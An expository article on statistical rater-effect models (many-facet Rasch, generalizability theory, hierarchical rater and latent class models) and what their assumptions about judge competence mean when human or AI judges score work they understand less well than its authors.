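# Rater-effect models when the judge knows less than the author

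## How graders' scores are corrected, and what the correction takes for granted

Rater-effect models are statistical models that adjust scores for differences between the people who gave them. They come from educational testing, where an essay's mark depends partly on the essay and partly on who read it. A scanner can score a multiple-choice sheet against a key, but people have to judge essays, spoken answers, works of art and the written steps of a mathematics problem, because two good answers may have little in common. This judging is slow and expensive, but McClellan explained in *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010) that testing bodies pay for it because such tasks test skills that multiple-choice questions measure poorly.

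The author is the person or AI system whose work is scored, and the judge is the person or AI system that scores it. (Testers call them the "examinee" and the "rater", and the models' names still use "rater".) The construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as skill in written German or the correctness of a proof. True quality is a piece of work's actual standing on the construct, regardless of what the judges think. The existence of true quality is an assumption, which Maris and Bechger (2003) state explicitly at the start of *Two Methods For The Practical Analysis Of Rating Data*.

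Reliability is how far scores would repeat with other judges of the same kind, and validity is how far they track the construct. Scores must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. McClellan gives the example of height, which a tester can measure very reliably but which does not indicate how well a student writes.

### What the judge adds to the score

A rater effect is a systematic pattern in scores that comes from the judge and not from the work. The usual list is short:

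- Severity is a tendency to score all work lower than other judges do; its opposite is leniency. One teacher gives every essay a point less than her colleagues would.
- Central tendency is a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. Nearly every essay gets a 3 out of 5.
- Halo is the spread of one impression across separate criteria. A graceful style lifts the mark for factual accuracy.
- Drift is a change over time in how a judge applies the same criteria. An essay that earned a 4 on Monday would earn a 3 on Friday.

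Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, describes severity as the most pervasive and damaging of the known effects. It is also the easiest to remove. For judges who know less than the author, discrimination matters more than severity. Discrimination is how strongly a judge's scores rise as true quality rises. A judge with no discrimination gives scores that are unrelated to quality, even though their average may be ordinary.

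### The correction in numbers

Suppose two judges read the same five essays.

| Essay | Judge A | Judge B | Judge B plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The two judges never give an essay the same score, but they rank the essays in the same order. Judge B scores 1 point lower than Judge A on average, so the tester adds 1 point to every score Judge B gives. This helps when only one judge has read an essay. A 3 from Judge B now counts as a 4, so the writer is no longer penalized for being assigned Judge B. The correction makes the two judges' scores comparable, but it can't show whether Judge B is too harsh or Judge A too kind, so the corrected scores may still be wrong.

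The many-facet Rasch model corrects the scores of many judges at once by estimating each judge's severity together with the quality of the work and the difficulty of the task. Thomas Eckes applied it to a test of German as a foreign language in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Eighteen trained specialists scored 307 essays, with two specialists scoring each essay. One of the eighteen also reread two essays from each colleague's pile so that the data linked all the judges.

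Rater 13 and Rater 03 scored 21 of the same essays and agreed on only five. Rater 03 gave the higher score in all sixteen disagreements, which is close to the pattern in the table above. The judges as a group still differed in severity after training. Adjusted for which essays each judge scored, the harshest judge's average was 3.00 and the most lenient's was 4.23, on a scale from 2 to 5.

Raters 13 and 16 agreed on 12 of their 20 essays, one of the highest rates in the group, but the model's estimates placed them as the two harshest of the eighteen judges. They agreed partly because they were equally severe. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox, because high agreement between judges does not guarantee accurate scores.

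### How testing bodies secure competent judges

Before anyone estimates an offset, testing bodies work hard to make sure that the judges understand what they are reading.

Testing programs start by recruiting graders who know the subject. The College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take for college credit, reports that more than 31,000 educators scored over 20 million answers in 2025. It tells applicants that high school teachers must currently teach the subject and that college staff must have taught a comparable course within the past three years. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2021) requires anyone who scores its high school tests to have a four-year degree and a degree related to the subject.

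Judges need training as well as knowledge of the subject. McClellan describes how the testing organisation ETS usually trains them. Judges study a rubric, which sets out the requirements for each score level, and then sample answers that experts have already scored. They practise, discuss their mistakes and take a test. A judge who fails it twice may not score on that shift, and those who pass must requalify before each new shift. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, treat this repeated calibration as a control on drift. Another check is to have today's judges rescore answers from an earlier session, and Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, study the statistics for detecting drift.

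During live scoring, supervisors give judges some papers that experts have already scored, without telling them which ones. In England's school exams, these papers make up about 5% of what an examiner marks, according to *Marking consistency metrics*, a study by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira for the exams regulator Ofqual. The study used 16.4 million marking records, nearly all from these papers, to estimate how often a candidate receives the grade that senior examiners would have given. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The low figure does not necessarily mean the marking was bad, because some answers could reasonably receive any of several marks and the system records only one. Rhead and colleagues also acknowledge that the senior examiners' mark may be wrong, especially where most examiners settle on a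 different one.

Double scoring, where two judges read the same answer independently, covers more ordinary and borderline work than the planted papers can, but it only checks whether the judges agree. McClellan points out that two judges can agree and both be wrong in the same way. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, add in a footnote that an error common to all judges produces no difference between their scores. To test whether judges are right, testing bodies need a score from somebody more expert. They can get one from the planted papers, which experts scored in advance, or from backscoring, in which a scoring leader rereads a sample of the answers that judges have already marked and corrects the wrong scores. The expert scores on the planted papers serve as trusted labels, which are scores known to be right from a source better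 than the judge. Both checks work because somebody senior knows more than both the judge and the author.

### Two assumptions

Correction for severity assumes, first, that judges can rank the work correctly. A third judge might give the five essays in the table 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2. The average is 2.4, the same as Judge B's, so the same correction applies and brings it level with Judge A's. But the worst essay still outranks the best, because the correction moves every score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

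The same assumption can hide inside a proof. Maris and Bechger consider yes-or-no ratings by two judges whom the tester draws at random, and recommend keeping only those on which the two agree. When the judges disagree, exactly one of them is right, and from this it follows that

P(one judge is right) − ½ = [P(right, given that both agree) − ½] × P(both agree).

They conclude that agreed ratings are at least as trustworthy as a single judge's. That holds if the bracket is zero or more, but the proof omits the case where it is negative. If the two judges err independently and each is right 80% of the time, their agreed verdicts are right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with work whose merits are hard to see, their agreed verdicts are right 31% of the time, which is worse than a single judge's. Maris and Bechger give fatigue, misread guidelines and poor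 handwriting as examples of why a judge misses the true rating. They leave out failure to understand the subject, which is reasonable for a well-run exam.

Correction also assumes that the construct stays the same across authors and judges. This assumption is shaky even in ordinary testing. Eckes found that trained, experienced judges fell into types, some attending mostly to vocabulary and syntax and others to correctness or fluency. McClellan notes that in the sciences the right answer itself can change, as it did on whether Pluto is a planet. The risk grows when the work is too hard for the judge to understand. A judge who cannot follow a proof may score its layout and confident tone instead. That score then measures something different from the score the same judge gave to an easier proof, but the model puts both on one scale.

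### What it means for a judge to know less

Many judges are now AI judges, which are language models prompted or trained to score work, typically against a rubric for things like correctness, clarity and completeness. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) describes the practice as common where automatic measures fall short. AI judges have rater effects too, and sometimes these are of the simplest kind, a constant difference in leniency. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the alternative judges were more lenient than the main one by a roughly constant amount and ranked the models in the same order. A judge's leniency can also vary between benchmarks. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another, so a correction learned on the first would have pushed its scores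 the wrong way on the second.

Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker of a regulated qualification in England. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson (2026) stresses that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity. Agreement among AI judges is even weaker evidence. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests AI judges in many languages, and its five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that they share some errors.

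AI judges often grade systems stronger than themselves. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) draws its judges from the strongest models of the previous half-year and has them assess newer ones. People who grade a system more expert than they are are in the same position, and in both cases there may be no senior examiner to consult.

How much this matters depends on what the judge lacks. Being unable to produce the work need not do much harm by itself. For example, solving a hard Sudoku takes a long search, but checking a filled grid takes a minute. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models gain most from checking answers on tasks of this sort. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from frontier mathematics. It had three models check their own solutions step by step, and each model's rate of correct verdicts was consistently higher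 than its rate of correct steps. That is a low bar, however, because a model that approved every step would have the same rate for both.

A judge may also be unable to check the work, which is much more serious. One generally has to know a date to tell whether a stated date is right, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* concludes that for some tasks checking takes essentially the same knowledge as solving. *The Future of Facts* (2026) did find that models verify facts better than they generate them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. Checking can even be harder than producing an answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that an author needs only one correct answer and can choose an easy one. The judge has to rule on whatever is submitted, including borderline cases. Creative and other open-ended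 work has no exact check. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), picking the outputs a judge prefers then raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one of them is good.

The judge may also lack information that the author has, such as the customer's file, the raw data, or the rules the author was working under. Some evaluations instead give the judge more information than the author. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), every AI judge has a reference answer or full solution that the author doesn't, so the judge does not need to be the better mathematician. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), models predicted how a computer environment would respond, and three AI judges saw the real response. The judges differed in severity but ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

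Giving a judge the document it lacks does not always help. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), AI judges assessed 120 episodes of AI agents at work, with and without the applicable policy document. The policy made no difference to the weaker judge. It made the strongest judge too strict, and one measure of that judge's performance fell by 0.156, to 0.580.

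## What the rater models estimate, and where they assume competence

Every rater-effect model allows judges to differ in some ways and treats them as alike in others. The most widely used model allows judges to differ in severity but assumes they can rank work. Later models only partly relax that assumption.

### The many-facet Rasch model

John Michael Linacre introduced the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. He built on a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which a person's chance of getting a test item right depends on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. Linacre subtracted a further term for the judge. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the help page for Linacre's own software, gives a formula that comes to this:

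log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − η − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one lower, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds between two neighbouring scores. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the author's ability (or the quality of a single piece of work, if the tester treats each piece separately);
- δ, the difficulty of the task;
- η, the severity of the judge;
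- τₖ, the step from score k−1 to score k, which is larger where the scale makes that step hard to earn.

All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Zero logits means even odds, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In a pass-or-fail test, 1 logit in the author's favour gives a 73% chance of passing and 2 logits give 88%.

Suppose a lenient judge (η = −1) and a severe judge (η = +1) mark the same task, whose difficulty is zero. The formula gives these chances of a pass:

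| Author's ability | Lenient judge | Severe judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |

Longer scales work the same way. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2 with steps at −1 and +1, an author of ability 1 gets the top score 72% of the time from the lenient judge and 21% from the severe judge.

The severe judge's column is lower throughout, but both columns must rise because θ enters the formula in the same way for every judge. Wang, Wu and Qiu (2025) point out in *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* that better students therefore have a higher chance of passing whatever the judge's severity, so the model assumes that all judges are competent.

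The way the model estimates severity makes this assumption hard to notice. According to Winsteps, raw scores are "sufficient statistics" for severity. For a given set of work, the severity estimate depends on the total points a judge gave, not on which pieces got them. Judge B and the third judge in the earlier example both gave 12 points, so the model would give them the same severity estimate, although the third judge had the essays in nearly the wrong order.

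Assuming that judges were competent was reasonable where the model first spread. Winsteps counted about 500 serious uses of the software in 2009, most of them in medicine, where independent experts judge whether a candidate may practise. To address the worry about bad judges, Winsteps also offers fit statistics, which flag scores that are improbable under the fitted model. These catch a lone judge who ranks weak work above strong work. But the expected scores come from the same pool of judges, so if most of them misread a difficult answer, the statistics may flag the one who understood it.

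### A use on AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI researchers had collected while training models to summarise text. Fifteen trained judges scored summaries of 639 news articles for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in different ways. One source was human writers, and another copied each article's first three sentences. The judges agreed only moderately, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

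T5 had the highest raw average among the language models, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented how the models compared, because lenient judges had rated some models and harsh judges had rated others.

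I̶t is not clear that the new ranking is the better one.

The study had no outside measure of summary quality to check its results against, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call those results a proof of concept. They also fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not estimate the parameters separately in a single model covering all 19. Each fit has its own zero point unless the analyst links them, so comparisons between sources are uncertain. Most judges also scored all 19 summaries of each article they took, so there was limited room for some sources to get harsher judges than others.

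Many judges gave a 7 most of the time, especially for accuracy and coherence. The summaries may have been good, or, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge, the judges may have been unable to tell the score levels apart. A model that gives every judge the same discrimination cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Letting judges differ in discrimination

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, give each judge a discrimination parameter, α, which they call consistency. Without a similar multiplier that they add for tasks, their formula is

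log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = α(θ − δ − η − τₖ)

They also let the steps τₖ vary from judge to judge, which captures habits such as central tendency. The effect of α is easiest to see in a pass-or-fail test with difficulty, severity and step all at zero:

| Judge's discrimination | Weak author passes (θ = −2) | Strong author passes (θ = +2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
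| −1 | 88% | 12% |

If a judge's discrimination (α) is near zero, their scores depend very little on the quality of the work. In Uto and Ueno's formula, a value of exactly zero makes every score equally likely. This is an odd way to model ignorance, since a judge who can't follow the work may well give everybody a 4. Wang and colleagues use a version in which α multiplies only the author's ability, so a judge with no discrimination can still pass 90% of the work, regardless of its quality.

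A value below zero would mean that better work gets lower scores, which could happen if a judge marks down correct but unfamiliar arguments and rewards familiar mistakes. Neither version allows negative values. Uto and Ueno estimate the logarithm of α, which exists only for positive numbers, and Wang and colleagues confine discrimination to between 0 and 1 to keep the estimates stable. A judge who reliably prefers the worse work will therefore tend to get an estimate near zero, as if the scores were noise.

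Requiring α to be positive also determines which end of the scale is good, by assuming that the judges reward good work. Reversing the sign of every term in Uto and Ueno's formula, including α, leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model fits the scores equally well whether the judges reward good work or bad work. More scores from the same judges therefore cannot test this assumption.

Incompetence does limited damage when it produces only random errors, because these largely cancel across judges and tasks. Uto and Ueno simulated 30 authors, five tasks and ten judges, then replaced half the scores from six of the judges with random ones. Their model's ability estimates still correlated 0.983 with the true values, and those from a Rasch model without the discrimination parameter correlated 0.965. The simulation did not include errors that pushed several judges the same way on the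 same piece of work.

In Uto and Ueno's experiment with real essays, 34 university students wrote essays and graded one another's, and ten other students graded them under special instructions. Three of the ten had to grade each essay within 15 seconds. Uto and Ueno expected these three graders to be inconsistent, but the graders' estimated consistency was not low. Perhaps 15 seconds was enough for these essays, or perhaps the careful graders were responding to the same surface features as the hurried ones. The consistency parameter would be high in both cases, because it measures how closely a judge's scores follow a scale that the judges' scores define.

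*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds the effects of scoring order. A judge may mark an essay down because it follows a brilliant one, so the model estimates how far the previous author's ability shifts each judge's severity. It also estimates a single curve, shared by all judges, for how discrimination changes over the session as they warm up or tire. Discrimination again enters as a logarithm, so even an exhausted judge's discrimination stays above zero.

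### Where a judge is most informative

A judge with high discrimination can still be of little use for a particular author. Wang and colleagues propose a capability index, which measures how fast the judge's chance of passing the work rises as ability rises:

κ(θ) = (dP/dθ) / Δ

The constant Δ is set so that the best possible judge has an average index of 1 over the whole population of authors. In the Rasch model, the slope dP/dθ equals P(1 − P), and Δ is about 0.207. The slope is largest when P is one half, which happens when the author's ability equals the task's difficulty plus the judge's severity. This point is the judge's threshold, and the judge's verdicts are most informative about work close to it.

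Suppose a severe judge has η = 2 and the task has difficulty zero. An author of ability 2 has an even chance of passing, and the index is 1.21. An author of ability −1 passes 5% of the time, and the index is 0.22. The judge fails nearly everyone at that level, so the verdicts barely distinguish poor work from very poor work. A lenient judge has the same problem with strong authors, because nearly all of them pass.

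Wang and colleagues found an example in data from four judges who scored essays by 363 students. One judge had the highest possible discrimination, 1.00, on essays about family, but was so lenient that 338 of 440 ratings were passes. That judge's index averaged 0.76. Another judge, with a discrimination of 0.88 on essays about school and a less extreme threshold, averaged 0.90.

They conclude from the formula that severe judges are more informative about able students, and that judges can raise their capability by adjusting their severity. This advice is reasonable if a judge's discrimination is the same at every point on the scale. But someone who cannot follow an advanced proof will not learn to tell good ones from bad ones by failing more of them. The threshold in the formula marks the point where the judge's verdicts change from mostly fail to mostly pass, which may be unrelated to where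 the judge's knowledge runs out. A model with a single discrimination value per judge also cannot represent discrimination that falls as quality rises.

Wang and colleagues also simulated the effect of ignoring discrimination. Twenty judges, with discrimination ranging from 0.05 to 1, each scored 50 students on 40 tasks. The Rasch model estimated the judges' severity without bias, as it was designed to do. But because it treats all judges as equally discriminating, it overestimated the capability of the worst judge by 0.83. That judge's true index was about 0.04, but the model made the judge look about as capable as the best one.

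The model also compressed the range of the students' estimated abilities. The best student's true ability was 2.74, but the model estimated it at about 0.62 on average. The weakest student's true ability was −1.90, and the estimate was about −0.50. The students stayed largely in the right order because every judge scored every student and no judge had a negative discrimination. Including the discrimination parameter reduced the errors for these two students to 0.15 and 0.03.

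### Why more judges seem to give unlimited precision

The Rasch model also overcounts evidence when several judges score the same essay. Suppose ten judges read one essay by a student who was having a good day. All ten scores reflect the good day, so they are weaker evidence of the student's ability than ten scores on ten essays would be. The model treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence about the student, so the standard error shrinks towards zero as judges are added, even though the student has written nothing more.

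Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, compare this with generalizability theory, an older method that does not make the mistake. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores into parts that come from authors, tasks and judges. Testers use it to decide whether to pay for more tasks or for more judges. If an author completes J tasks and R judges score each piece of work, the error variance of the author's average score is

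σ²(work)/J + σ²(judge)/(J × R)

where σ²(work) is how much the quality of one author's work varies from task to task and σ²(judge) is the variation between judges of the same piece. Extra judges reduce only the judges' part. With three essays and both variances set to 1, the standard errors are:

| Judges per essay | Correct standard error | If every score counts as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
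| 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.58 | 0 |

The theory also gives a reliability coefficient, the variance between authors divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the variance between authors is also 1, two judges per essay give a coefficient of 0.67, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.75.

Generalizability theory makes its own assumption about competence by defining the true score of a piece of work as the average score that judges of this kind would give it. High reliability then means that the observed scores are close to that average. The reliability coefficient does not measure whether the average is right, which is a question of validity.

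### The hierarchical rater model

Patz and colleagues solve the precision problem by putting an "ideal rating" between the author and the judges. This is the score that a judge with no bias and perfect reliability would give the piece of work. Nobody observes it, so the model estimates it from the judges' scores.

The model has two stages. In the first, the author produces the work, and a Rasch-type formula with no judge in it gives the probability of each ideal rating ξ:

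log(P(ξ = k) / P(ξ = k−1)) = θ − δ − τₖ

In the second, each judge turns the ideal rating into an actual score. A matrix describes how, with one row for each ideal rating and one column for each score the judge might give. Five score levels would need 25 probabilities per judge, so Patz and colleagues use two parameters to fill in the whole matrix:

P(score k, given ideal rating ξ) is proportional to exp(−(k − ξ − φ)² / 2ψ²)

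The parameter φ is the judge's bias, and here a negative value means a severe judge, the reverse of the Rasch convention. The parameter ψ is the judge's variability. Patz and colleagues fitted the model to a fifth-grade mathematics test in Florida. In a first analysis of three tasks, the least consistent of seven judges had a bias of −0.25 and a variability of 0.72, which produces this matrix:

| Ideal rating | Gives 0 | Gives 1 | Gives 2 | Gives 3 | Gives 4 |
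|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 54% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3% | 32% | 52% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 32% | 52% | 12% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 37% | 60% |

One of the most consistent judges, with a bias of −0.02 and a variability of 0.06, gave the ideal rating practically every time.

The model can represent a judge who cannot tell any of the levels apart, because a very large ψ makes all the rows alike. But each time the ideal rating goes up by one, the centre of the row also moves up by one. The two parameters therefore cannot describe a judge who separates a 0 from a 2 easily but sees no difference between a 3 and a 4. The full matrix could describe this judge with identical rows for 3 and 4, but it needs 20 free numbers per judge. As a compromise, Patz and colleagues suggest letting the bias depend on the ideal rating, which they intend for judges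 who overuse the middle of the scale.

DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, describes the judge's stage differently and applies the result to several ETS tests. Signal detection theory treats the judge as forming a noisy impression of the work and comparing it with personal cut-offs. In the pass-or-fail case, where the ideal rating ξ is 0 or 1,

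P(pass) = F(aξ − c)

F is a curve that converts any number into a probability, c is the judge's cut-off, and a is how far apart good and bad work seem to the judge. If a is zero, good and bad work pass equally often. Wang and colleagues print the expression inside F with the opposite sign, which would make good work less likely to pass.

In this model, the capability index reduces to the judge's pass rate for good work minus the pass rate for bad work. A judge who passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work has an index of 0.7, and one who passes 60% of each has an index of 0.

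### The ideal rating as a consensus

Once the judges have determined an essay's ideal rating, more scores for that essay add no information about its author. Patz and colleagues cite Louis Mariano's proof that the standard error can never be smaller than it would be if the tester knew every ideal rating.

Patz and colleagues compared the Rasch model with the hierarchical model on simulated scores for 500 authors, with five tasks and three judges. They generated the scores from the hierarchical model, so it was bound to do well. For the author in the middle of the range, the 95% interval was 1.26 logits wide under the Rasch model and 2.18 under the hierarchical model. The narrower Rasch intervals failed at the extremes. The strongest author's true ability was 6.03, but the Rasch interval ended at 3.78, while the hierarchical model's reached 6.12.

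The Florida data are a fairer test. They cover 557 students and 11 tasks, with six scores for each answer. For one student, moving from three tasks to eleven narrowed the interval from 2.21 to 1.73 logits, and then tripling the number of scores per answer did not change it. For another, the extra scores widened the interval from 1.26 to 1.50, possibly because the judges disagreed about that student's work. The hierarchical model also fitted these data far better than the Rasch model, perhaps partly because it has a variability parameter for each judge, which the Rasch model lacks.

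Uto and Ueno object that the model has too many unknowns to estimate, since each piece of work adds its own ideal rating. The Florida data alone contain more than 6,000 of these ratings. When judges know less than the author, the meaning of the ideal rating matters more than the number of ratings. Patz and colleagues define it as the verdict of a perfect judge, but they also say that its estimate, which the model bases only on the scores given, can be viewed as a kind of consensus among the judges who scored the work.

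When Patz and colleagues analysed only scores from judges working under the same arrangement, one Florida judge's variability was 0.05, which is close to perfect. When they added scores from judges working under other arrangements, it rose to 0.37 because the consensus had changed, although the judge's own scores had not. By the same logic, a judge who correctly fails a flawed proof that everyone else passes will look unreliable, and the model's estimate of the ideal rating will be the wrong verdict. Adding judges who make the same mistake will reduce the uncertainty in that estimate.

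Patz and colleagues mention one way to bring in outside information, which is to estimate the judges' parameters from papers whose ideal ratings experts have settled in advance. Without such papers, the models make these assumptions:

| Model | What it estimates about judges | What it assumes about competence |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch model | Severity; in some versions, use of the scale | Every judge tends to score better work higher, and all discriminate equally well |
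| Generalised Rasch models (Uto and Ueno; Wang and colleagues) | Severity and discrimination; in Uto and Ueno's version, use of the scale | Judges may discriminate poorly, but none prefers worse work |
| Dynamic extension (Mignemi and colleagues) | The same, plus the influence of the previous author and changes over the session | Discrimination may change over the session but stays above zero |
| Generalizability theory | How much scores vary between judges | The average of many judges is the right score |
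| Hierarchical rater model (Patz and colleagues) | Bias and variability | Scores rise in step with the ideal rating, which the judges' consensus determines |
| Signal detection version (DeCarlo) | Cut-offs and the ability to tell categories apart | Judges may detect quality poorly, but their pooled scores still identify the true categories |

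## Why errors that all judges share cannot be seen in their scores

The rater models all estimate the quality of a piece of work from what the judges' scores have in common. This works well when the judges make different mistakes, because those mistakes largely cancel. Mistakes that the judges share remain in the estimate, and a little algebra shows that more scores from the same kind of judge can't reveal them.

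### The four parts of a score

Suppose that every judge scores every piece of work, and write each score as

score = q + b − c + e

- q is the true quality of the work.
- b is the shared error, the mistake that every judge makes on this piece. It is positive for a proof with a gap that nobody notices and negative for a correct proof whose method nobody recognises.
- c is the judge's severity.
- e is noise, which differs from judge to judge and from piece to piece.

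Both q and b belong to the piece of work, so they are the same for every judge. In the table below, Judge B is one point more severe than Judge A and there is no noise.

| Proof | Judge A | Judge B | If the judges are right | If they share errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | q = 4, b = 0 | q = 2, b = +2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | q = 3, b = 0 | q = 3, b = 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | q = 2, b = 0 | q = 4, b = −2 |

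In the last column, the judges have ranked the proofs in exactly the wrong order. They missed a serious gap in proof 1 and mistook an unfamiliar method in proof 3 for an error. But the scores are the same either way, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. This is true of any set of scores, because replacing q with q + b and b with zero leaves every score unchanged. The scores can determine only the sum q + b, which is what the hierarchical model's ideal rating estimates.

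Comparing judges doesn't reveal b either, because the difference between two judges' scores for the same piece is

(c₂ − c₁) + (e₁ − e₂)

Exact agreement and kappa depend on how often two judges' scores match, and judges who share the error b can match on q + b as easily as on q. Correlations between judges can't separate b from quality either, because anything that makes the judges' scores rise and fall together increases the correlation.

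The same algebra explains why fit statistics may flag the one judge who understood the work. The fitted model expects a score of q + b − c, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected one. A judge who makes the shared error leaves a residual of e, which looks like ordinary noise. A judge who does not make the error gives q − c + e and leaves a residual of e − b. In the last column of the table, that judge would be two points away from the expected score on two of the three proofs.

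### Why extra judges improve reliability more than validity

Suppose the tester has removed severity, and the other three parts vary independently, with variances of 1 for q, 0.5 for b and 0.5 for e. If the tester averages the scores of R judges, then

reliability = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5/R)

correlation with true quality = 1 / √(1 + 0.5 + 0.5/R)

The shared error counts towards reliability because other judges of the same kind would repeat it.

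| Judges | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With ten judges, the scores look almost perfectly reliable, but their correlation with true quality has risen by only 0.09 and can never pass 0.82. Even with unlimited judges, a third of the variance in the average score is shared error. The tester can calculate the reliability column from the scores, but not the correlation column, which requires knowing how much of the 1.5 comes from q. If somebody trains an author to raise these scores, the training rewards b as much as q.

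Judging more pieces by each author helps when b arises from accidents of particular pieces, such as one misleading diagram, because b then averages out over many pieces. A habit of the author, such as a confident tone that impresses every judge, recurs in each new piece, so averaging does not remove the error it causes.

### Severity is relative to the pool

If every judge becomes one point more severe and every piece of work one point better, no score changes. The scores therefore show only how severe judges are relative to one another. The analyst usually sets the average severity to zero, even if every judge in the pool is two points too generous.

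Eckes distinguishes between comparing judges with one another (an internal frame of reference) and comparing them with a criterion such as expert scores (an external one). He places the many-facet Rasch model, the hierarchical rater model and generalizability theory in the internal group. In the same journal issue, Margaret Wu (2017) warns that the judge who differs most from the others may be the best one. A judge who separates essays sharply will score weak essays lower and strong essays higher than colleagues do. A testing body that checks only for discrepancies between judges may send this judge for retraining.

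Wu recommends estimating discrimination as well as severity. This helps with judges who are merely timid or erratic, but when all the judges share an error b, the judge whose scores track q + b most closely gets the highest discrimination estimate.

In the second part of the special issue, George Engelhard, Jue Wang and Stefanie Wind (2018) compared judges with an external standard. They took the scores that 20 judges had given to 100 essays by seventh-grade students and modelled how far each was from the score that three experts had assigned. This can expose a shared error, because an essay that misled all 20 judges shows up as hard to score accurately. It fails if the essay also misled the experts, because b then cancels out of the difference between the judges' and experts' scores, just as it does between two ordinary judges.

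### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Some methods seem to escape this limit by estimating how often each judge is right without any trusted labels. Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for doctors' assessments of patients. It usually starts by taking the majority verdict on each case as the truth. It then counts each judge's errors against those verdicts, recalculates the probable truth with more weight on the judges who erred less, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. Walter and Irwig, who reviewed such methods for medical data, call them latent class models because the true class of each case is hidden.

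Three judges are enough to show why this can work. Suppose they each pass or fail the same proofs, make their errors independently, and are as accurate on good proofs as on bad ones. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the proofs, Judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and Judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Let p be a judge's accuracy and a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, from which it follows that

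2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = a₁ × a₂

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Therefore

a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

If a₁ is 0.8, Judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't use an answer key, gives 80% for Judge 2 and 70% for Judge 3.

But the equation determines only the square of a₁, so a₁ could equally be −0.8. In this second solution, Judge 1 is right 10% of the time, Judge 2 20% and Judge 3 30%. Every verdict that is probably right under the first solution is probably wrong under this one. The analyst rules out the second solution by assuming that the judges are better than chance.

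The assumption can be fairly weak. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a latent class model to repeated verdicts from a language model, and assumes only that the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The smallest model it tested barely met this condition, accepting about 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones. Majority voting needs a stronger assumption, because the majority of many verdicts will be correct only if the judge is usually right about both kinds of answer. Both assumptions are less safe when the judges may not understand the work.

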